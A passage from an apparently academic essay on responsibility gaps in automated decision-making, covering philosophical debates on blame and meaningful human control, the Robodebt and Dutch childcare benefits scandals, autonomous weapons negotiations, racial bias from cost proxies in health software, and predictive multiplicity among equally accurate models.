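Other philosophers think ordinary ways of holding people responsible already cover these cases. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process, which people can extend to new kinds of technology. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017) that everyday concepts of responsibility are robust enough to handle such machines. People already know how to deal with dogs that bite, employees who exceed their instructions and buildings that collapse.

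These comparisons are helpful, but some of them end with nobody to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of the view by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept this outcome. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates it. Simpson and Müller think people should treat intelligent machines the same way, provided that the total risk falls, the risk to each person is minimised, and the tolerated failure rate is set as low as is technically feasible.

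Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have agreed standards for bridges, so an investigator can judge whether the builders of a collapsed bridge were careful. It is much less clear what reasonable care would be for a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users together. The objection is a good one, but bridges once lacked standards too, and regulators and professions could develop them for these systems.

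Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and the person who has to choose carries a heavy burden. Handing the choice to a machine could spare them that burden, as with a doctor who has one ventilator and two patients. But Susienka's argument for human decisions supports the opposite conclusion in these same cases, because the patient who goes without may want somebody to have borne the weight of the choice.

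In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that much of this dispute is an old one about responsibility itself. Some philosophers think that facts about who is responsible come first, and that blame is right when it matches them. On this view, there is a gap whenever nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Others, following P. F. Strawson, start from attitudes such as resentment and gratitude and the practices people build around them. If people following those practices reasonably resent whoever deployed the machine, there may be no further fact about responsibility for them to miss. Oimann and Tollon conclude that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility, not from advanced technology. This explains why the two camps can agree about how a system works and still disagree about whether there is a gap, but it doesn't settle whom the 200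 refused employees should resent.

Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the most pressing risk is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. Telling officers that nobody is responsible for a learning weapon gives them an excuse to do so. That would be a bad effect of Matthias's argument, but not evidence that it is wrong. Seumas Miller argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not rule out their use under some restricted conditions. One such condition might be an area of open sea with no civilian ships, where unexpected behaviour could do less harm.

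### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Somebody might take responsibility for a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough rank could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the officer has agreed to the arrangement. But an officer could agree out of ambition, and punishing him for a massacre he neither intended nor could have prevented would look like punishing him for volunteering.

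In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener rejects that version and defends a milder one. He argues that people cannot simply make themselves deserve punishment, but they can make themselves answerable, much as they can create a permission by giving consent. They can do this even after the harm has happened. For example, a bank director could tell the refused employees that she will answer for the model's decisions about them, and they could then demand explanations she did not owe them before.

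Trystan Goetze, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), thinks that the people who make and use a system have a duty to take responsibility for its decisions. He compares them to the parents of a child who breaks a neighbour's window. The parents are not to blame as if they had thrown the ball, but they should apologise, explain and put things right. Goetze calls the relationship that creates such duties "moral entanglement". Part of a parent's identity is tied to the child, and it is unclear how far the parent's own actions led to the child's. The developers of a loan system, and the bank employees who deploy and maintain it, are entangled with it through their professional roles. They should be available to explain its decisions, correct its mistakes, and replace the system if nobody can explain what it decides.

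This reply is the most useful one for harm that careful people could not foresee. The 200 employees want to have their applications reconsidered and to be told what went wrong, and entangled people can do both without pretending to be guilty. But nothing in the account makes anyone come forward. It also doesn't settle how a software company and a bank should share the duty when both are entangled, and each may wait for the other to apologise.

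Strict liability would deal with that by making producers pay for harm their products caused, even if they had done nothing wrong. Goetze notes that Helen Nissenbaum proposed it for software in the 1990s. It would compensate victims and give producers a reason to take care, but it wouldn't settle who is to blame.

### Many hands

Responsibility can also become hard to assign when nothing in the system learns. Suppose the software company tests its model only on homeowners and mentions this in an appendix. A product manager at the bank extends it to tenants, the risk committee approves the change based on a summary, and someone in another department cuts the staff who monitor complaints. The model then refuses hundreds of tenants who would have repaid. Each of these decisions was a small mistake that would have been harmless without the others.

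Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Nissenbaum treats it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that claim ownership of software while denying liability for it. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Investigators found faults in the software, the machine's design, the testing, and the manufacturer's handling of accident reports.

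When many people contribute to a harm, there can be a shortfall of blame even if none of them is entirely innocent. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's definition of a responsibility gap includes cases where the blame each individual deserves does not match the blame the harm seems to call for. Four people with minor lapses may each deserve only a mild reprimand, while the tenants feel that somebody has seriously wronged them. One answer is to blame the organisation, whose job was to stop small lapses from combining.

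Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the problem of many hands to argue that Matthias identified only one responsibility gap and one cause. They distinguish four gaps, each in a different kind of responsibility. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to the bank.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Nobody could have foreseen how the payroll change would affect the model |
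| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The loan officer cannot tell an applicant why the model put her risk at 30% |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions to citizens | A welfare agency buys the same model, and the supplier keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | The engineers think that wrongful refusals are the bank's concern, and the bank thinks that they are the engineers' |

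One responsibility gap can exist without the others. A bank that uses a simple points table can explain every refusal and still have nobody who thinks it their job to check whether the table is fair. If the bank uses an opaque model instead, a director may clearly deserve blame for buying it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that better explanations or new liability rules would each solve only part of the problem, and they recommend designing whole organisations and systems for meaningful human control.

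### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual figures in their tax records. If the two did not match, it sent the person a request for an explanation. If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips that were several years old, the system could spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average. In its automated form, the scheme applied this fixed rule and raised many debts without an official examining the case.

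Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income, and receives A$500 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights.

- Averaging gives her A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight.
- At that income the benefit falls by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450, so she seems to have been entitled to only A$50.
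- The system concludes that she owes 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. In 2021 a judge of the same court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

A Royal Commission with the power to compel witnesses and documents reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. But the proposal went to Cabinet without a warning that it required new legislation. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who presented it, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he had seen the warning a few weeks earlier and did not ask why it had been removed. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also criticised other ministers and senior officials, some for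 defending the scheme after its faults had become clear.

The consequences for individuals have been slower. The commission used a sealed chapter to refer some people to other bodies. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector then criticised its handling of a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the anti-corruption commission announced that it would investigate them after all.

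No human decided that the woman in the example owed A$5,850, but several people could answer for the rule that produced the figure. The case does not count against Matthias's argument, because the rule was fixed and anyone could have found the error by hand. Officials could not plead ignorance, since they had the legal advice and soon had the complaints.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case is closer to the kind of system Matthias had in mind. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), describes the model as self-learning and reports that its inputs included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to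 Amnesty, the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

The model selected families but did not set the penalty. Under the authority's "all or nothing" reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. A family that received €12,000 and could not document €300 of its own contribution might have to repay all of it. Many other families came under suspicion without the model, because officials investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them.

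In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing the strict law and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021. That month the public prosecution service decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly because its risk model used nationality in a discriminatory way.

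Institutions therefore answered for the affair more clearly than individuals did. The number of people involved explains this better than the model's learning does, since people wrote the law, applied the all-or-nothing rule and gave the model information about nationality. Both scandals may also make it look easier than it is for inquiries to find the people responsible. Parliaments and governments set up inquiries when a harm is large and looks like somebody's fault, so harms that nobody could have foreseen are less likely to get one.

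Learning did make some difference. Someone at the tax authority could have explained the all-or-nothing rule, however unjust, to a parent, but the officials who handled her file could not have told her why the model had picked her, because they saw a high score without the reasons for it. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the model contributed more to a gap in accountability than to a gap in culpability.

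## Meaningful human control as a middle position

The Dutch officials handled files without knowing why the model had picked them, while the bank's risk committee could study its model thoroughly without ever seeing a file. Some philosophers conclude that human control doesn't depend on a person's presence at run time. They think choices made at design time can count as human control over what a system does later, but only under certain conditions. They call control that meets these conditions "meaningful human control".

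Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the leading account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Its two conditions, tracking and tracing, adapt an older theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

### From one mind to a whole system

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which sets two conditions on the process that leads them to act.

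- The process responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise the reason and act on it in a fairly wide range of circumstances. Somebody with agoraphobia may see a person outside who needs help, know that he ought to go, and be unable to leave the house. His phobia does not respond to the reason.
- The process is the person's own. She has taken responsibility for it, which means she sees that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of them. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing, however, may respond well to reasons through a process that is not really hers.

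Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to processes that extend beyond one person's mind. When a bank uses software to handle loans, the software, screens, staff and procedures together form the process through which people at the bank act.

Tracking, their version of the first requirement, means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system would behave differently.

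The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee. It starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer won. She comes back, sees Federer about to win, and concludes that he is this year's champion. He does win this year's final, so she is right, but she would have believed it even if he had lost. Software can be right in the same way. One image classifier told wolves from huskies very accurately, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. So a system can have an excellent record and still fail to track.

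Tracing is their version of the second requirement. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. With a machine, responsibility may trace back to somebody else. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

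Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system's capabilities and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No one meets both requirements, which creates a responsibility gap.

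Neither condition guarantees that a system does any good. If a commander knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is still under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons, though bad, and she is plainly to blame.

### Two banks

Suppose a bank offers small online loans to customers who have received their salary in an account there for at least two years. Software approves or refuses each application within seconds, and no officer sees them.

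Before the launch, the head of lending has her team take old applications and change one fact at a time. The estimated risk goes up when they add a debt and stays the same when they change the postcode. The tests also show that the model's estimates are wrong for people who have just come back from parental leave, so the software now requests a recent payslip from those applicants before it scores them. She knows roughly what mistakes remain, approves the launch, and arranges for complaints about refusals to come to her.

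This bank seems to pass, because the outcomes vary with the things the bank has reason to care about, and the head of lending understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. Limiting the loans to customers whose income the bank can see also helps, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to meet the tracking condition by simplifying the system's surroundings, for example by building separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists.

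At a second bank, an officer signs every file. Years ago, one of its branches used a paper form with no box for savings, and many of that branch's borrowers defaulted when a local factory closed, so the model learned to treat a blank savings entry as a sign of high risk. A new applicant has €40,000 in savings but leaves the box blank because the website marks it as optional, and the model calculates a 30% risk of default. The officer, who has two minutes for each file, sees the score and signs the refusal. Engineers at the software company had noticed the problem but assumed that the bank's officers would catch such cases. The officer knows that she is responsible for refusals but assumes that the engineers tested the model properly.

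This bank fails both conditions. It fails tracking because the refusal depends on an empty box, just as the classifier's answer depended on snow, and it fails tracing because nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility required. The officer is part of the system too, so she could have repaired the tracking by asking about savings and overruling the score, but her signature alone did not repair it.

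The second bank shows that a person's presence is not sufficient for meaningful control, but showing that it is not necessary takes a further argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking and tracing necessary conditions but do not claim that they are sufficient together. A critic could therefore agree that the first bank meets both conditions and still add a third, that a person must take part in each decision. Some opponents of autonomous weapons want a similar rule, under which a person decides on each attack shortly before it happens.

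Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can control things, in the sense that matters morally, from a distance and through technology. The tenant with the standing order is an everyday example. They therefore partly agree with Mark Roorda, who argues that commanders can have enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch a weapon. But they think he assumes too quickly that commanders will understand what they are launching. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to judge in advance, including whether the enemy could take over the weapon's software.

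This position adds conditions to the wider loop that make it much more plausible. But even with these conditions, if the first bank refuses an applicant, nobody has considered her application.

### Whether control requires tracking

Wood (2026) accepts that people can exercise control in advance but rejects the tracking condition. His counterexample in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* is an office thermostat. The owner sets it to a comfortable temperature, forgetting that a visiting colleague needs a warmer room for medical reasons. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but the owner still controls it and has used that control badly. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and is to blame for firing it.

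Defenders can reply that the system includes the owner, who could have turned the heating up. But the owner forgot, so the whole system did not respond to the colleague's needs either. The drunk driver is also a problem for them. His driving does not respond to reasons when he crashes, but he is still responsible because his earlier decision to drink did respond to reasons. By analogy, a careless deployer could be responsible for a system that tracks no reasons. Tracking therefore seems too strict a condition for blaming people, though it remains a good standard for designing systems.

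Wood would rely on limits that people set before activation. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using heavy machinery. They can also restrict its range and set it to switch off after an hour. Wood assumes that the users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

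### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track *relevant* human reasons, but they do not specify whose. The reasons may come from designers, users, legislators or others. At the bank, shareholders want profit, the sales staff want to lend more this month, and applicants want the bank to consider their circumstances.

One reply is that a system should track only good reasons, not whatever motivates people. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) attributes this view to Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) but doubts that it works in every case. A gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, has no good reason to go, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse.

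Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. The system acts on an immediate reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver wants to steer, so the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstacle, the car takes back control, because her wish to steer now conflicts with the more distant aim of safety. They accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

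Kozlovski thinks the difficulty is more basic, because even when everyone agrees on the relevant reasons, those reasons often don't determine what to do. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either. Ranking such reasons numerically would require a unit of measurement that may not exist.

The bank's threshold has this problem. The 10% figure is based only on the €1,000 profit on a good loan and the €9,000 loss on a default. If the bank raises the threshold to 20% to avoid turning away so many people who would have repaid, it is treating each loan to such a person as worth an extra €1,250, since 0.8 × (1,000 + 1,250) = 0.2 × 9,000. The shareholders might prefer to set this extra value at €0 and the applicants at €3,000, and it is hard to see what would make any of these figures correct.

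This does not show that the bank lacks control. People who choose between two reasonable careers still control the choice, and tracking requires only that a system respond to reasons, not that the reasons always favour one outcome. Kozlovski's objection is stronger when somebody has to explain a particular result. If a system recommends giving an organ to one patient and the reasons for a second patient are just as good, the doctor cannot justify the choice by citing the first patient's age. Kozlovski suggests that systems might detect such cases and pass them to a person, which would put a human back in the loop for those cases only.

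### How much understanding tracing requires

Tracing requires someone to understand what the system can do, which could mean knowing either how it usually behaves or how it works inside. Kozlovski notes that the vagueness is deliberate, so that people can adapt the account to different uses.

He discusses a case from Kevin Baum and colleagues, in which a personnel manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant because an accredited hiring system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't. He knows what the system is for and that the final decision is his. Even so, it seems he is not to blame for the discrimination, and he cannot explain it.

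A sensible standard would require the head of lending at the first bank to know which kinds of case the system gets wrong and roughly how often, and to be able to do something about it. Knowing only that the system sometimes makes mistakes would be too weak a standard, because Herbert and almost everyone else who uses such a system would meet it. If somebody had to be able to explain every output, even the head of lending might fail. This middle standard is compatible with Santoni de Sio's view that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

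Understanding can also go out of date. After the payroll change, the bank's model was the same, but what the staff knew about it was no longer true. A bank that meets the standard at launch can fail it a year later if nobody keeps checking.

### Whether anyone can measure it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracking to be demonstrable, and they accept that in practice people will have to decide how much reliability is enough. Some of this is easy to test. The second bank could take 1,000 old applications from people with savings, delete the savings entry, and count how many outcomes changed. But somebody would first have to suspect a problem with the savings entry. Tracking concerns how the system would behave in a great variety of possible situations, and testers can try only the ones they think of, so a system could pass 99% of its tests and still fail in situations nobody thought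 to test.

Tracing is harder to measure. An exam can show whether the head of lending knows the model's weaknesses, but not whether she would act on a warning. Wood's limits on time, place and range are much easier to verify, but a weapon can meet all of them and still attack the wrong vehicle within the permitted area.

### How people assign responsibility

While the philosophical account concerns who *is* responsible, the conference paper *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments on whom people *hold* responsible. All participants read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency and wrongly gives low priority to one, who dies a preventable death. They then rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

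In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, with the nurse in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. The ratings for the AI system were about the same in all three. The ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board were similar whether the nurse was in or on the loop, but clearly different when she was out of it. That difference was largest for the nurse, at more than 1.39 standard deviations, and was more than 0.73 for the others. Baum and Laux regard the distinction between in and on the loop as a difference in kind, but participants seem to have cared whether the nurse could intervene, not whether the decision needed her approval.

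The second experiment had 520 participants and six versions, which combined the three roles with a system that either met or violated the tracking and tracing conditions. Violating the conditions shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board, but made no significant difference to the ratings for the AI system or the nurse. The paper calls this shift pronounced, but the effect accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board (partial eta squared of 0.021 and 0.034), which most psychologists would call small.

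These results only partly fit the account. Participants blamed the people higher up more when the conditions failed, although under the account a failure of tracing can mean that nobody is responsible. They may reasonably have thought that putting such a system into use was negligent. But they did not excuse the nurse, even though she may have had no way of knowing about the fault. An organisation that puts a person next to a bad system can apparently expect the public to keep blaming that person. Both experiments used a single medical story, and popular opinion cannot settle who deserves blame.

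### The weapons talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaigning of Article 36, a British group. In 2013 its member Richard Moyes called for such control over individual attacks. Countries were soon discussing the idea under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that governments liked the phrase because it was easy to understand and ambiguous enough for opposing sides to accept. In August 2018 the treaty's expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. The agreement went no further, and Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box". They proposed that a person should normally choose each target, with exceptions that states would negotiate. For instance,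 a human veto might be enough for a purely defensive system such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

Wood objects that requiring control over every individual attack is a "ban in disguise", which would also outlaw many existing missile defences. By 2025 the expert group's draft used "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The passages Wood quotes require a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use".

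That wording does not require anybody to approve each attack, so limits that commanders set before launch could count as control. Design alone would not be enough, because the people responsible for using the weapon must be able to predict its effects, however well the manufacturer understands it. In this respect the draft is stricter than the tracing condition, which a designer can satisfy.

The talks mainly cover autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare such weapons with software that recommends targets to a person, who may come to approve its suggestions passively. Judged by tracking and tracing, the distinction between the two is a poor basis for deciding what the talks should cover, because that person may provide no more control than the officer at the second bank.

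On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the report sets out elements for a future agreement without fixing that agreement's legal form. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked the treaty's November review conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol.

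The conference did not agree to this. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

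## Whether setting the criteria settles the individual case

Under the draft from the weapons talks, a weapon's effects should be adequately predictable to the people responsible for using it. Prediction matters for loans too. Whether the people who set the criteria also settled the individual cases seems to depend partly on how well they could predict the criteria's effects.

Suppose the bank replaces its model with one written rule to refuse anyone who earns less than €20,000 a year. The manager who writes the rule has settled every clear case. The bank will refuse an applicant who earns €12,000, and the manager could have told her so before she applied. He didn't need to have her in mind, because he chose the ground for refusing her. The rule is similar to the standing order for rent, and the view that design is enough is most convincing in cases like these.

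### When training produces the criteria

With a learned model, people choose the data and the objective but not the criteria. Suppose the software company has records of 50,000 old loans. Its engineers decide that the score will be a weighted sum of factors such as income, debt and years in the present job, and that the weights should predict default as accurately as possible. The training program starts with arbitrary weights, scores the old loans, measures the errors, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them. It repeats this thousands of times. The final weights and the threshold together form the criteria. If an applicant with one year in her job scores just above 10% and her neighbour with two years scores just below it, no engineer chose to separate the two.

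Samuel would have called these weights derived from the programmer's intentions, but the programmer's only intention about them was that they should predict well.

People can still settle part of what a learned model does. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built possible replacements for RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They allowed only whole-number weights and ruled out negative ones, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise an inmate's score. Training chose the weights, but within limits that people had set for every case. The resulting table of weights is also short enough to read, and a committee that studies such a table before adopting it can know roughly as much about its effects as the manager knows about his income rule.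 So whether people can work out the effects of criteria before adopting them matters more than whether the criteria were written or learned.

### Predicting cost instead of need

People who design a system often want something they can't measure, so they choose something measurable to stand in for it. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to find those patients. Insurance databases record what each patient cost but not what each patient needed, so the software predicts next year's cost.

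*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used product of this kind at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software didn't use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

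Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care and trusted it less. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care.

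To test the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
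| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. None of the retrained models came near a better-known figure from the same work, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers kept replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy.

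The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined cost with health, the measured bias fell by 84%.

Those who think design is enough can fairly point out that a single human choice at design time changed who got help. The doctors at run time made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

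But this is evidence that the designers caused the individual outcomes, and it counts against the claim that they decided them. The manufacturer chose to predict cost, as was standard in the industry. It apparently didn't know that its software ranked sicker Black patients the same as healthier White patients until the researchers contacted it. If adopting a program means choosing all of its outcomes, the manufacturer chose thousands of outcomes that went against its own aim of finding the sickest patients.

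A written rule can have unforeseen effects too. The manager with the income rule may not realise that it mostly excludes part-time workers with children. But he knows why it excludes each of them, whereas the hospital wrongly thought it was passing over patients because they were healthier.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training can produce more than one model even after people have fixed the data and the target. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for problems in which models that perform almost equally well make conflicting predictions about the same people.

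Leaving aside the bank's 10% threshold, the software company could train two models that simply predict whether each borrower will repay or default, and test them on 10,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows. If each model is wrong about 1,000 borrowers, both are 90% accurate, but they can disagree about as many as 2,000 borrowers because they may be wrong about different ones.

Only two answers are possible, so the models agree when both are right or both are wrong, and disagree when exactly one is wrong. Let *k* be the number of borrowers both models get wrong.

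- Model A alone is wrong about 1,000 − *k* borrowers.
- Model B alone is wrong about 1,000 − *k* borrowers.
- So the models disagree about 2,000 − 2*k* borrowers.

If they make the same mistakes, *k* is 1,000 and they never disagree. If they share no mistakes, *k* is 0 and they disagree about 2,000 borrowers, or 20%. If their mistakes are statistically independent, they share about 100 and disagree about 1,800 borrowers.

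Marx and colleagues prove the general version. If the best model has an error rate of *R* and a competitor's is at most *ε* higher, the two can disagree about at most 2*R* + *ε* of the cases. This limit rises with the best model's error rate. Their smallest example reaches the limit. It has 100 people in four groups of 25, and four models that are each wrong about a different group. Any two models disagree about 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which model somebody picks.

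Each model is correct for 1,000 − *k* of the 2,000 − 2*k* borrowers in dispute, which is exactly half. For these borrowers, relying on either model is no better than tossing a coin, although both models do far better overall.

Suppose that the two models differ only in their random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order in which the old loans are used in training. The company used 42 for the first model and 43 for the second, and it sells the first. If this model refuses a borrower whom the other would have approved, she was refused because the seed was 42. Somebody typed that number and so helped cause the refusal, but that person had no idea whom it would affect, so no designer chose her outcome. Designers have a better claim to have settled the cases in which the two models agree, which are at least 8,000 of the 10,000.

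Models can also conflict when their yes-or-no predictions match. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model puts a case's risk at 9.3% and a competing model puts it at 40.0%. Presumably both figures fall below the cutoff between yes and no in that example. At the bank, however, the loan officer would read the file of an applicant at 9.3%, while the system would automatically refuse an applicant at 40.0%.

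### How much they disagree in practice

The bound gives only the worst case, so how much multiplicity matters in practice has to be measured. Marx and colleagues used eight sets of US criminal justice records. For each, they found the most accurate model of a simple type and then searched for competitors at most one percentage point less accurate. One set covered 5,380 people scored by a commercial tool called COMPAS. A single competitor gave a different prediction from the best model for 17% of them. The best model misclassified 32.7%, so the bound would have allowed up to 66%. At least one competitor gave a different prediction for 44% of the people in this set. Across the eight sets, the share of people with at least one differing prediction ranged from 4% to 53%.

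These figures come from a search designed to find disagreement. When Marx and colleagues instead varied the settings developers might ordinarily try, the 17% fell to 7% and the 44% to 10%. The lower figures are probably better for estimating how much two competent teams' models would disagree, and the higher ones for estimating how many people could complain that an equally good model would have treated them differently.

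Singh and Castillo found less disagreement than earlier work might suggest. They compared 78 models for RisCanvi on 1,881 people released in 2019. A typical model of this sort misclassified about 35% of them, so two models could have disagreed on about 70%. Two models picked at random agreed about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. The models had very different weights but mostly made the same mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo think their extra conditions, such as the ban on negative weights, may have narrowed the range of possible models. If so, when designers settle more in advance, individual outcomes depend less on which model happens to be chosen.

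*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found much more disagreement between models in college admissions. The researchers built two models with the same features and method but slightly different historical data. The two were similarly accurate, yet they put over 70% of applicants to a selective American university in different tenths of the ranking. That figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it is, because it counts even a move from the seventh tenth to the eighth. The researchers then showed admissions officers one score or the other at random for 19,545 applications. On average, showing the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers read whole files and used the score as one consideration among many, so the arbitrary differences between scores mostly didn't affect their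 decisions. No one reviews the bank's 9,000 automatic letters in this way.

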